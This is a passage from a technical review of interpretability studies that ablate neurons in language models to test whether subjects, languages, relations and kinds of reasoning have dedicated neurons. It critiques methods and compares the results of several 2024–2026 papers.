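| High-school chemistry | 81 | 86 | 97 |
| College chemistry | 78 | 80 | 108 |
| High-school biology | 98 | 99 | 85 |
| College biology | 98 | 96 | 75 |

On average, removing a subject's neurons lowered accuracy by 19% of its original value on that subject's exams and by 4% on the exams for the other two subjects. The separation is clearest for biology. Chemistry doesn't pass the column check, because removing the physics neurons lowered scores on both chemistry exams slightly more than removing the chemistry neurons did. Individual cells are noisy. For example, the college chemistry percentages are all consistent with an original score of 40 correct answers, so the difference between 78% and 80% is one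 question.

The neurons were selected using one kind of text and tested on another, so neither the exam format nor a few memorable questions can explain the pattern. The paper reports no random control, but the three subjects partly serve as controls for each other. Removing the neurons for ArXiv, a collection of mostly technical research papers, cut high-school chemistry to 75% and high-school physics to 83%, which was more harmful than removing either subject's own neurons. Physics and chemistry evidently depend on more than the neurons selected for them.

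Removing neurons for PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, cut the score on the professional medicine exam to 65% of its original value, while the computer security score stayed at 101%. The pattern is less clear outside the sciences. Removing neurons for legal documents left the professional law score at 100%, but removing hardly any of the other sets affected that score either, so the law exam may be insensitive to neuron removal.

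These results are consistent with the finding that no neuron has a share above 0.60, since a set of neurons can matter for biology even if none of them is active mainly on biology. But they are evidence against the stronger conclusion that removing neurons can't affect one subject much more than another. Armstrong and colleagues may have missed such differences because they used broad categories, with chemistry and biology in the same one.

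### Neurons for single questions

Gradient-based methods can find neurons that affect an answer without being especially active on its subject. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) applies one such method, QRNCA, to 552 MMLU questions on high-school biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography. QRNCA looks for the neurons that affect each answer in the chat version of Llama 2 7B.

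They raised a neuron from zero to its normal value in 16 steps and added up how strongly the probability of the correct letter responded at each step. They repeated this with three differently worded prompts and shuffled the options, so that a neuron for the letter B wouldn't look like a neuron for the answer. They kept the neurons whose score was at least a fifth of the highest score, which gave each question a cluster. Next, they multiplied each neuron's score by

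log(number of clusters / (number of clusters containing the neuron + 1)).

With 552 clusters, this factor is 3.9 for a neuron that appears in 10 of them and 1.3 for one that appears in 150. Finally, the researchers took the 20 highest-scoring neurons and discarded any that appeared in more than 30% of the clusters, which left about 13 neurons per question. Many of the discarded neurons promoted option letters, punctuation or words such as "and".

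Chen and colleagues then set these neurons to zero and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer for the question used to identify them and for random questions from unrelated fields. The extended version of the paper (2024) gives the figures used to calculate their ratios.

| Neurons set to zero | Change on their own question | Change on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | +0.1% | +0.1% |
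| Most active neurons | −45.4% | −45.1% |
| Attribution alone | −82.8% | −74.1% |
| Attribution, with widely shared neurons scored lower | −59.3% | −33.6% |
| Full method, with common neurons removed | −27.7% | −5.0% |

Zeroing the neurons selected by the full method hurt performance on the original question 5.6 times as much as on unrelated ones. The method achieved this by filtering out the most influential neurons, so each filter also reduced the effect on the original question. The last filter raised the ratio from 1.8 to 5.6 but slightly narrowed the gap between the two losses, from 26 to 23 percentage points. Doubling the neurons' values instead of zeroing them raised the probability of the correct answer by 77% on the original question and 18% on unrelated ones. Zeroing them changed the model's answer in 18.2% of cases, compared with 0.3% for random neurons.

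This is good evidence that a dozen neurons can matter for a question, but it isn't evidence of neurons for biology in general. The researchers chose and tested each set on the same question and didn't report its effect on other biology questions, so the neurons could be specific to a single fact about electron transport. The researchers also measured damage outside the subject, but they pooled the unrelated questions, so the results don't show how ablating neurons chosen for one subject affected each of the others.

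Academic subjects appear to share most of the neurons the method finds. When Chen and colleagues combined the neurons for all the questions in a subject, the Jaccard overlap between any two subjects was between 0.35 and 0.49, compared with about 0.002 for random sets of the same size. A similar dataset in six languages gave overlaps of only 0.02 to 0.13. Zeroing the neurons found with the language dataset lowered the probability of the correct answer by 56.2% on the original question and raised it by 1.6% on unrelated ones. So although Chen and colleagues report visible regions for subjects, they agree with Armstrong and colleagues that languages are much easier to separate. The regions come from heatmaps of neuron positions, and a neuron's position within a layer is arbitrary, so only the differences between layers are meaningful.

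Chen and colleagues also tried to answer new questions using only a subject's combined neurons, by choosing the option whose probability was most sensitive to them. This was right for 96% of biology questions and 67% of chemistry questions. However, each subject had only about 20 questions, and the wrong options came from other subjects, so recognising the topic could be enough to choose correctly. Chen and colleagues report no comparison with neurons from a different subject.

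*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a single "STEM neuron" in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. The researchers fixed neurons at values from −2 to 2 and found one in the twelfth layer that had a disproportionate effect on science and engineering questions. This compares effects across subjects, but a search over enough neurons will find one that affects some subjects more than others by chance, so the neuron needs a second test on new questions. The paper also predicts a question's subject from correlations between neurons. This is further evidence that the subject can be decoded from neurons, but it doesn't test whether those neurons are necessary.

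### Neurons for relations and tasks

Some of the better-controlled evidence concerns domains much narrower than an academic subject. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that handle one type of fact, such as who runs a company or where its headquarters are. For each of 12 relations, they ranked neurons in Llama 2 by how well their average output separated prompts about that relation from prompts about others. They zeroed the top 3,000, which is 0.36% of the feed-forward neurons they counted in the 7B model.

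Each set was tested on 50 new facts that shared no people, companies or places with the facts used to select it. Zeroing the set noticeably lowered accuracy for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons, averaged over ten draws, made little difference. Every set's effect on every other relation was also measured. Zeroing the neurons for a person's father lowered accuracy on mothers, which is unsurprising because the two sets shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons. Zeroing the neurons for which sport someone plays lowered accuracy on playing positions, but not the other way round. Accuracy sometimes fell on less related facts too, and in other cases it rose on another relation.

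Testing on new facts rules out neurons that respond only to particular names, but the selected neurons may still respond to particular wording. A prompt such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is?" keeps most of its words when the company changes, so some of the neurons may respond to the word "CEO". Liu and colleagues found that some of the neurons also matter in other languages, which suggests that those neurons respond to more than an English word.

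A neuron can also lower accuracy on a task, as in the cases where ablation improved it. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, criticise earlier methods for looking only at neurons that support an ability. They also argue that multiple-choice benchmarks draw on several abilities at once, so methods that look for the neurons behind one ability don't suit them. A physics exam question likewise requires reading, arithmetic and handling answer options as well as physics, so a set of "physics neurons" might contain neurons for any of these.

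Leng and Xiong (2024), in *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, tested for neurons specific to whole tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 12 datasets. Six were for classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and six were for writing text, such as summaries. They then scored neurons by the absolute value of the gradient times the activation, and removed the top 10% for each task. Average classification accuracy fell from 87.7% to 76.0%, compared with 84.8% after removing random neurons. The average score on the writing tasks fell from 45.6 to 32.0, compared with 42.3 after removing random neurons.

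They also built two six-by-six damage matrices and report that every diagonal value was clearly the largest in its row and column. The choice of tasks makes it harder to interpret this as strong evidence for task neurons. The six classification datasets form three pairs, with two datasets each for judging sentiment, detecting paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If the model had a part for judging sentiment, removing it should reduce performance on both sentiment datasets about equally. A loss concentrated on one of them suggests neurons for the features of that dataset, such as its subject matter or prompt format. The model had just been fine-tuned on these datasets, so it could easily have learned such features, and the matrices don't show whether the same neurons were specialised before fine-tuning.

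## Results for language and kinds of reasoning

Academic subjects may not match the divisions within a model, because exam questions draw on several abilities at once. Neuroscientists group tasks by the brain network they engage. One network responds to language, a second to demanding formal problems such as arithmetic and logic, a third to other people's beliefs and feelings, and a fourth to the behaviour of physical objects. People with damage confined to the language network can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic. Researchers have looked for the same divisions in language models.

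### Language units found with a brain localizer

AlKhamissi and colleagues used their localizer to find the residual-stream units that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words. They zeroed the top 1% in each of ten models and measured the damage on two sets of grammar tests (SyntaxGym and BLiMP) and a broader collection of language tasks (GLUE). Averaged over the ten models and three benchmarks, the score fell from 73.3% to 44.8%. Zeroing the same number of random units lowered it only to 70.9%. The intact Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", while the damaged model repeated the word "fool".

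These units matter for language in every model tested, but they don't form a language module. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a model without them can't understand its input, so it can't do any task posed in words. In a damage matrix, the language row would have large losses in every column. In humans, by contrast, reasoning can survive the loss of language.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt that the units are specific to language. A few units in each layer take values up to 20 times as large as the others, and just rounding these values can ruin a model. If the localizer picked out such units, zeroing them would break the model regardless of their role in language.

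Large values alone wouldn't get a unit selected, because multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves Welch's t unchanged. But an outlier unit that also differs reliably between sentences and non-words would be selected, and the random control would miss most such units. The damage from zeroing random units can be uneven. In Gemma-2B, zeroing a random 0.5% of units lowered performance by less than one point on average, while zeroing a random 1% lowered it by more than nine. Repeating the test without the outliers, much as Armstrong and colleagues left out the most active neurons, would show how much of the damage the outliers cause.

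AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried the localizer for beliefs described earlier and one for demanding reasoning, which compares 100 hard sums with 100 easy ones. They report specialised social units in four of ten models and specialised reasoning units in three.

The tests may be partly to blame for these mixed results. The reasoning test was a set of mathematics questions with four options, and three of the intact models scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%. One of the three, Llama 2 13B, still counts as a positive case because its score fell from 29.4% to 25.5%, compared with 28.7% after random ablation. Phi-3.5-Mini shows the clearest loss, from 40.3% to 32.1%, while random ablation did no harm. AlKhamissi and colleagues expected the loss to grow with difficulty, but in this model it shrank from 14.0 points on the easiest questions to 4.6 on the hardest. (The hardest questions had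 less room to fall, since the intact model scored only 31.9% on them.)

In the social test, models chose between two possible locations for where a character believes an object is. The intact Llama-3.2-3B was right 93% of the time when the character's belief was true and only 10% of the time when it was false. It evidently tended to answer with the object's real location, so an ablation could change its score on false beliefs just by changing that tendency. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are better evidence. Zeroing its "belief" units lowered accuracy on false beliefs from 81.0% to 64.5% and left accuracy on true beliefs at 75.3%. Random ablation lowered accuracy on false beliefs only to 76.6%.

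### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks: eight in language, twenty formal (nine in arithmetic, four in logic and seven in code and algorithms), nine physical and nine social. A physical task might be to predict whether an object floats or sinks, and a social one to judge how someone feels after losing a competition. They kept a task for a model only if the model got both versions right in at least 60% of the task's minimal pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Qwen2.5-72B met this threshold on all 46 tasks and OLMo-2-32B on 35.

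For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons by attribution patching, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. At this threshold, the average overlap between tasks' neurons was 12.9% within domains and 3.0% across them. They then ablated each task's neurons with counterfactual values while the model did each of the other tasks. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

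The results for individual models in the paper's table average 23.5 and 2.7 points instead. The order of averaging probably explains the difference. The higher figure probably comes from averaging each pair of tasks over the models that qualified on both, which gives full weight to tasks that few models could do. The difference hardly matters, because all six models show the same pattern. The ratio of the two losses ranges from 6.1 in Mistral-Small-24B to 12.3 in OLMo-2-32B. It doesn't rise steadily with size, since the 123-billion-parameter model has a ratio of 8.5.

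The table gives the results for each domain. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the same domain | Loss on other domains when this domain's neurons are ablated | Loss on this domain when other domains' neurons are ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
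| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Social tasks share significantly more neurons with each other than with other tasks (p = 0.017), but social reasoning is the only domain whose ablation contrasts aren't significant (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

Language looks almost completely separate, but the language tasks cover a narrow range. Five of the eight depend on whether a word is singular or plural, as in "this man" and "these men". A sixth tests gender agreement, and the remaining two test words such as "any" and the names of categories. Many of the "language" neurons could therefore be neurons for grammatical number.

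Attribution patching on minimal pairs also leaves out neurons that are steadily active on all English text. This probably explains why Han and colleagues could ablate the language neurons they identified without harming reasoning, while AlKhamissi and colleagues found that ablating theirs disabled everything.

Han and colleagues also checked whether the four domains emerge without labels. They linked each task to the five tasks it shared the most neurons with, ran a standard clustering method on the resulting network and divided the result into four groups. They compared these groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of tasks belongs together, corrected for chance. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.78 here, so the clusters match the domains closely. The researchers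 chose the number of groups, so this doesn't show that the tasks naturally form four groups.

### Physical and social reasoning

The averages in the table don't show how much physical and social tasks depend on the same neurons, because Han and colleagues pool the losses in all other domains. One can still calculate the losses between two particular domains.

Multiplying each average loss by the number of task pairs behind it, and adding both directions of ablation, gives the total cross-domain loss that involves each domain. The totals are about 2,784 points for physical tasks, 1,902 for social, 2,558 for formal and 255 for language. Write PS for the total loss between physical and social tasks, and LF for the total between language and formal tasks. Adding the physical and social totals and subtracting the other two cancels everything else:

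2 × (PS − LF) = 2,784 + 1,902 − 2,558 − 255 = 1,873.

PS is therefore about 936 points more than LF. Assuming that ablating one domain's neurons doesn't on average improve another domain, LF is between 0 and 255 points, so PS is between 936 and 1,191. Across the 162 combinations of a physical and a social task, counting both directions, the average loss is between 5.8 and 7.4 points.

Social tasks lose only 7.9 points when one another's neurons are ablated. Ablations between social and physical tasks do nearly as much damage on average, which helps explain why the contrast for social reasoning isn't significant. Physical tasks are easier to distinguish as a group, since they lose 16.0 points from ablating one another's neurons. By the same calculation, the average loss is 4.4 to 5.1 points between formal and physical tasks, and less than 3 points for every other combination of domains.

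The causal evidence clearly separates these language tasks from the reasoning tasks, and formal reasoning from social and physical reasoning. It only weakly separates social reasoning from physical reasoning.

### Checks on wording and format

Tasks in the same domain also resemble each other on the surface. Physical tasks mention materials, and social tasks mention people. Han and colleagues checked in two ways whether such similarities could explain their results.

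The researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters. It got both versions right in 77% of pairs in the language tasks, but in only 3% to 9% in the three kinds of reasoning, which is below the guessing level because GPT-2 tended to give the same answer to both versions. Tasks in the same domain shared 2.67 times as many neurons as tasks in different domains. Without the language tasks, the ratio dropped to 1.57 and the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). They conclude that the divisions appear only in models that can solve the tasks and don't come from the data.

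The check shows that similar vocabulary isn't enough to produce the full pattern in any model. But Han and colleagues exaggerate when they call the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model. With all the tasks included, the standardised difference between the two kinds of overlap is 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models. The comparison is also noisy because GPT-2 has only about 37,000 neurons. Each task's set contains about 37 of them, so two sets that share a single neuron have an overlap of 1.4%.

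**Similarity of the prompts.** As a second check, Han and colleagues tested whether the text of the prompts could reproduce the four groups. They used four measures of similarity to compare the prompts of each pair of tasks, then clustered the tasks by each measure.

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Averaged word meanings (GloVe) | 0.36 |
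| Shared words, with rare words counting more (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors | 0.04 |

None of the text measures comes close to the neurons. The researchers also fitted a regression to predict the overlap between two tasks from the similarity of their prompts and whether they belong to the same domain. Domain still predicted overlap after controlling for any one of the four measures (p < 0.001 each time). The domain coefficient was between 0.38 and 0.47 with three of the measures but only 0.14 with sentence embeddings. Similarity in meaning could therefore account for much of the domain effect, but not all of it.

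**Shared templates.** Neither check properly accounts for the format of the prompts. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which gives two solved examples, one for each possible answer, followed by a new case. For instance, the examples might show that peat moss "absorbs" light and window glass "reflects" it, and the model must then choose one of these words for charcoal. In 21 of the 36 pairs of physical tasks, both tasks use this template. Three of the nine social tasks, one on emotions and two on norms, also use a template with two examples.

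Comparing minimal pairs rules out neurons that respond only to the template, but not neurons that help the model match the new case to one of the examples and copy its label. These neurons affect the answer and respond differently when the correct label changes. The tasks on floating, bouncing and melting could therefore share neurons that have nothing to do with physics.

The GPT-2 results can't rule out that the overlap comes from neurons for using the examples. A model that fails to use the examples wouldn't have working neurons of this kind, so the overlap they cause would also appear only in capable models. The text measures can't rule it out either, because they compare words and meanings, not the steps needed to get from the examples to an answer.

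Han and colleagues could run a better test with their existing tasks. One emotion task uses the two-example template, while others just ask how a person feels. The first should share more neurons with the other emotion tasks if neurons follow the domain, and more with the task on floating and sinking, which also uses that template, if they follow the format. More generally, the researchers could compare the 21 pairs of a physical and a social task in which both have two examples with the 60 pairs in which they don't. They could also add shared format to their regression as another predictor.

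Templates probably aren't the whole explanation. Format is the biggest worry for physical reasoning, where most of the tasks share one template. Formal tasks don't use that template, yet ablations between formal and physical tasks still lower scores by 4 to 5 points. The formal domain also includes quite different formats, such as sums in digits, sums in words and short Python programs. But many of those tasks have a number as their answer, so some of the shared neurons may help to produce numbers.

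Han and colleagues also tested free writing by asking Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Zeroing language neurons produced grammatical mistakes but correct physics, while zeroing physical neurons produced fluent sentences with wrong physics. This pattern would be expected if the two sets of neurons were separate parts, and the prompt has no answer template. However, this is only one example, and it used the top 5% of neurons, a threshold at which ablation does considerable damage across domains.

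### Circuits for formal and functional language tasks

Hanna and colleagues tested a broader division, between *formal* and *functional* language tasks, in five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five tasks of each kind. Formal tasks require the right form, such as a verb that agrees with its subject or the plural of an invented word. Functional tasks use language for something else, such as naming a country's capital or keeping track of which box holds an apple.

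They compared circuits instead of sets of neurons. A circuit is a small part of the model that is enough to do a task. Its building blocks here are the connections that carry the output of one attention head or feed-forward block to a later one. To test a circuit, the researchers run the model on the original prompt but feed every connection outside the circuit with values from an altered prompt that calls for a different answer. They then calculate

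faithfulness = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅),

where m is the intact model's score, m_∅ is its score when everything comes from the altered prompt, and m_C is its score with only the circuit working normally. If these are 0.8, −0.7 and 0.6, the faithfulness is 1.3/1.5, or 0.87. For each task, they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

The formal tasks didn't share one circuit. The median Jaccard overlap between circuits was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks and 0.11 for mixed pairs. When the researchers clustered the tasks by overlap, the clusters didn't match the division between formal and functional tasks.

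The circuits differ in size, which limits how much they can overlap. The circuit for subject–verb agreement contains 0.71% of the model's connections on average, and the one for remembering the colours of objects contains 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.71/3.00, or 0.24. A median overlap of 0.11 is therefore less negligible than it looks, and nearly all the overlaps were well above chance.

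A different comparison did separate formal tasks from functional ones. Hanna and colleagues ran each task with only another task's circuit working normally, and found that circuits worked better on other tasks of the same kind than on tasks of the other kind. The two measures can give different results because overlap gives every connection the same weight. Two circuits might share the few connections that matter most and differ in hundreds of minor ones.

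This comparison tests whether part of the model is sufficient for a task, while ablation tests whether it is necessary. Both kinds of evidence point to some separation between grammar and other abilities. But the circuits treat each feed-forward block as a single unit, so they can't show whether two tasks use the same neurons inside it.

### Modules found without labels

All these experiments start from domains that the researchers chose. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead let an algorithm group neurons and texts at the same time. They recorded how active each neuron was on each text in three Qwen2.5 models and measured this relative to the neuron's own average. The algorithm then divided the neurons and the texts into K matched groups so as to maximise

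L = ξ × B,

where ξ is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own group. B is the harmonic mean of the group sizes, counting a group's size as its number of neurons times its number of texts, and it prevents the algorithm from creating tiny groups. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to the group that raises L most, then does the same with the texts, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

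The neuron groups make intuitive sense. Yu and colleagues had a language model summarise the texts that most activated each group, and the summaries suggested functions such as programming, mathematics and writing. In a chart of neuron groups against text groups, the high activity lies along the diagonal, where each neuron group meets its matching text group.

That chart is weak evidence of modules, because the algorithm sorts neurons and texts to make the diagonal as strong as possible and would produce some diagonal even from random numbers. It also has to put every neuron in exactly one group, so the groups can't overlap. The researchers choose the number of groups, K, so with K set to ten the algorithm would return ten separate "modules" even from a model that had none.

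In a more informative test, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the category of new texts from the average activity of each group. With 15 groups in the 7-billion-parameter model, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 79% when the groups came from K-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the new algorithm. The groups therefore carry information about the kind of text, but this doesn't show that the model needs them to process it. To test the groups as modules, the researchers would have to ablate each one and measure the damage to every category. With ten groups, each would contain about a tenth of all neurons, so it would be essential to compare the damage with that from ablating random sets of the same size.

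### Do brains and models converge?

Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop the same modular organisation as the human brain, and that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. They compare this to bats and birds evolving wings separately. One explanation for specialised brain regions is that they save energy, since fewer neurons need to be active at a time, but training a language model involves no pressure to save energy. They argue that if models specialise anyway, it may be because mixing different kinds of processing in the same neurons causes interference, both while the system works and while it learns.

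The results show that *some* specialisation can develop without a need to save energy. They also support a resemblance to the brain's divisions, since tasks that neuroscientists would group together share more neurons in all six models.

Two tasks in the same domain rely mostly on different neurons, at least among those selected. Their Jaccard overlap is 12.9%, which means that two sets of equal size share about 23% of their neurons. The human language network responds in much the same way to many kinds of language use. Nothing in these models looks like such a unified network, and Hanna and colleagues didn't find one for formal language tasks either.

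The brain side of the comparison also relies partly on predictions. Han and colleagues assigned many of the 46 tasks to domains according to what is generally known about each brain network because, as they acknowledge, neuroscientists haven't tested those tasks in people. AlKhamissi and colleagues did use brain recordings, and found that their language units predicted activity in the human language network better than random units did, but this advantage was clear only for very small sets of units. It wasn't significant in either of their two datasets for the top 1% of units, the share whose removal broke the models.

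Language models also didn't develop independently of people, because they learn from text that people wrote. If people mostly write about feelings in some texts and about sums in others, a model could develop separate neurons for them because of how its training data is organised. Interference might still be the reason it separates them, but comparing finished models can't show this. Researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on data that mixes the kinds of reasoning to different degrees, and see whether the overlap between the neurons used for each kind changes.

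## Why the answer depends on granularity

Ablation separates languages cleanly, kinds of reasoning fairly well and academic subjects only weakly. Liu and colleagues also found selective damage for single relations, such as who runs a company, so a domain's breadth alone doesn't determine whether it has its own neurons. The answer also depends on the size of the pieces the researcher removes from the model.

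### The token-partition hypothesis

Armstrong and colleagues explain their results by the training data. They propose that domain-specific neurons form "where and only where" that data was already divided at the level of tokens. Their argument has four steps:

1. English, Spanish, Chinese and code use largely separate tokens.
2. Text made of separate tokens changes separate neurons during training. Chinese text adjusts neurons that are useful for Chinese and mostly leaves alone the ones that the model uses for English.
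3. Academic subjects share their tokens. A question about cell respiration and one about differential equations are both in English, so they adjust mostly the same neurons.
4. Languages therefore get dedicated neurons, and subjects don't.

The researchers compared finished models without varying the training data, so they inferred this cause but didn't test it. Languages differ from subjects in other ways that could also explain the result. For example, a model has to predict Chinese at every token of a Chinese text, but it has to predict a biological term only occasionally in a biology text. Neurons that signal the language would improve predictions almost everywhere, so training might produce them even if two languages shared many tokens.

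Chinese and English clearly use separate tokens, because they have different scripts. The separation is less clear for English and Spanish, which share an alphabet, and for English and Python, because Python code is full of English words such as "return" and "print". Armstrong and colleagues give no figures for token overlap, but running each model's tokenizer over the four text collections would provide them.

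The overlaps between their neuron sets also don't follow the order expected under the hypothesis. In Mistral-7B, the Jaccard overlap is 0.0029 for Spanish and Chinese but 0.0001 for English and Spanish, which share far more tokens. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because ranking by domain share keeps all the overlaps low and the Spanish and Chinese texts came from the same collection.

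Two languages could share much of their vocabulary and still have little overlap in running text. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained models on two copies of English, each with its own tokens, and then let the copies share some of them. Sharing only the most frequent 2% of tokens gave a score of 59.9% on its measure of generalisation between the copies, and sharing 64% gave 89.0%. The score depended on how much of the text the shared tokens covered. The most common words of English and Spanish are mostly different, so the first step of the argument may hold for Spanish after all.

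This experiment is also good evidence that tokens matter, since the two copies had the same grammar. But it measured generalisation and didn't test for dedicated neurons.

**Do separate tokens change separate neurons?** The arithmetic of training gives no guarantee of this. If a neuron has activation aᵢ and output vector vᵢ, and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its block's output at some token, the gradient for the output vector is

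∂L/∂vᵢ = aᵢ × δ.

A Chinese passage therefore changes a neuron's output vector unless the neuron is nearly inactive on that passage. At the start of training the weights are random and most neurons respond to some extent to every language, so Chinese text changes most of them. A neuron that happens to respond more to Chinese will get larger updates from Chinese text. Separate tokens make it possible for this small preference to grow, but don't guarantee that it will.

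The results of Armstrong and colleagues suggest that it is uncommon for separate tokens to update separate neurons. If this usually happened, far more neurons should have specialised, but only about 1% had a domain share above 0.60 for a language or code.

Earlier training experiments also found that languages can share most of a model. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) varied how much vocabulary two languages shared during training, which changed performance on transfer tasks by only a few points. Sharing the transformer's weights was enough for the model to learn similar representations for similar words and sentences in the two languages. Even models trained separately on one language each, with no shared tokens or weights, learned similar representations. A small set of neurons dedicated to one language could still exist alongside this shared processing.

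Tokens played a limited role in two recent studies of bilingual models. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) found that models trained on Dutch and English mostly kept the two languages apart. One language affected the other mainly when words spelled the same in both shared an input vector, and the frequency of those words explained most of the effect. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compared models with four different tokenizers. Dividing the vocabulary more fairly between the two languages made their representations more alike in the early and middle layers, but hardly changed how much training on one language helped with the other. Armstrong and colleagues found their Spanish and Chinese neurons mainly in the final layers, so these tokenizer effects may have little to do with those neurons.

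The results of Han and colleagues are evidence against one part of the hypothesis, that domains with shared tokens lack their own neurons. Most of their tasks are in English, yet tasks from the same domain shared more neurons and depended more on each other's neurons than tasks from different domains did.

In the clearest case, arithmetic tasks written in digits and in words used many of the same neurons, even though "132 − 129" and "one hundred and thirty-two minus one hundred and twenty-nine" share almost no tokens. The tasks' similarity in vocabulary or input vectors also did not reproduce the four domains. Which neurons a task uses seems to depend more on what the model has to do with the text than on which tokens the text contains.

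Han and colleagues didn't check whether their neurons are active mainly on one domain. Their results contradict the hypothesis if a module only has to be separable, but not if its neurons must also respond mainly to one domain. The evidence is also weakest for the domains whose tokens are most alike. Physical and social reasoning both use ordinary English sentences, and they separated much less clearly than formal reasoning and language did.

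No one can properly refute the hypothesis without a measure of overlap. Armstrong and colleagues write that models divide their parameters by "script, vocabulary, and syntactic register". Physics has its own vocabulary and arithmetic arguably has its own register, so without a fixed measure, one could explain almost any module after the fact.

Han and colleagues' explanation is interference, either from signals getting mixed up while the model works or from overwriting while it learns. Their example of mixed-up signals is a detective novel, where predicting the next word might require logic to narrow down the suspects, social reasoning about motives and physical reasoning about a bullet's path.

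The two explanations predict separation between different kinds of domains. Mixed-up signals are a problem mainly when a single passage requires several kinds of processing, so they should encourage separation between domains that appear in the same passages. The token hypothesis predicts separation between domains whose texts differ. Most passages are in one language, so mixed-up signals don't explain language neurons very well, but overwriting during training might.

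### Two studies from August 2026

Armstrong et al. and Han et al. published apparently conflicting results in the same month, but their experiments differed in nearly every choice that affects the outcome.

| | Armstrong and colleagues, academic subjects | Han and colleagues, language and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | 4 subject categories | 46 tasks in 4 domains |
| Models | 3, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | 6, with 24 to 123 billion parameters |
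| Score | Domain share (activity) | Attribution patching (estimated effect on the answer) |
| Neurons in each set | Top 2%, or 4,587 to 9,175 | Top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 |
| Replacement value | Zero | Value from the other version of the problem |
| Outcome | Accuracy | Accuracy |
| Test of damage within a domain | Questions from the same subject, apparently the ones used to select neurons | Other tasks from the same domain |
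| Control | Random set of the same size | Sets selected for other domains |

Armstrong and colleagues ablated sets of 2% of neurons and report a ratio of within-domain to cross-domain damage of at most 2.4 for subjects. In Qwen2.5-32B, the ratio was 9.0 for the top 0.1% of neurons, 4.7 for the top 1% and 2.6 for the top 5%. Interpolating between the last two gives a ratio of 3 to 4 at 2%, so set size alone could account for most of the difference between 9.0 and 2.4.

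This comparison is rough, partly because 2% of a small model is far fewer neurons than 2% of a large one. The 9,175 neurons removed from Mistral-7B would be about 0.5% of Qwen2.5-32B, and interpolating to that percentage for Qwen2.5-32B gives a ratio of 5 to 6. If the number of neurons matters more than the percentage, set size explains less of the gap.

Two other differences suggest that the real gap is larger than these ratios imply. Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the loss caused by ablating a random set of neurons, which raises the ratio. For example, if the two losses are 20 and 11 points and ablating random neurons causes a loss of 5, the subtraction raises the ratio from 1.8 to 2.5. They also seem to have tested each set of neurons on the questions used to select it, which should inflate the loss in the set's own domain relative to other domains. Han and colleagues did neither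 and still found higher ratios.

The replacement value has the opposite effect on social reasoning. When Han and colleagues set neurons to zero, as Armstrong and colleagues did, the ratio for social reasoning was only 2.5, even with the top 0.1% of neurons, compared with 6.2 for physical reasoning, 8.9 for formal reasoning and 12.1 for language. By this measure, social reasoning is about as hard to separate as the academic subjects.

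The 2.4 figure is also somewhat doubtful, since the published means imply a ratio of at least 3.9 in one of the models. Han and colleagues measured the effect of set size on ablation in only one model, which is more than four times as large as any that Armstrong and colleagues tested.

Both studies could be right about the same model even without these differences in method. If a model had separate neurons for grammar, arithmetic and physical intuition, exam questions in every science would draw on all three sets, and removing the "physics" neurons would harm the other sciences too. The model would be modular, but its modules would correspond to skills rather than academic subjects.

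### Blocks, neurons and learned features

Li and Subramani kept the tasks the same and changed the size of the units. They tested five models on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, working out which of two named people receives an object, finding an object's colour in a short passage, easy science questions, and hard science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and took the top 10% as that example's circuit. The task's circuit S then contains every unit that appears in at least half of the example circuits C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. They measured how much of a typical example circuit the task circuit covers:

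reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ| over all examples.

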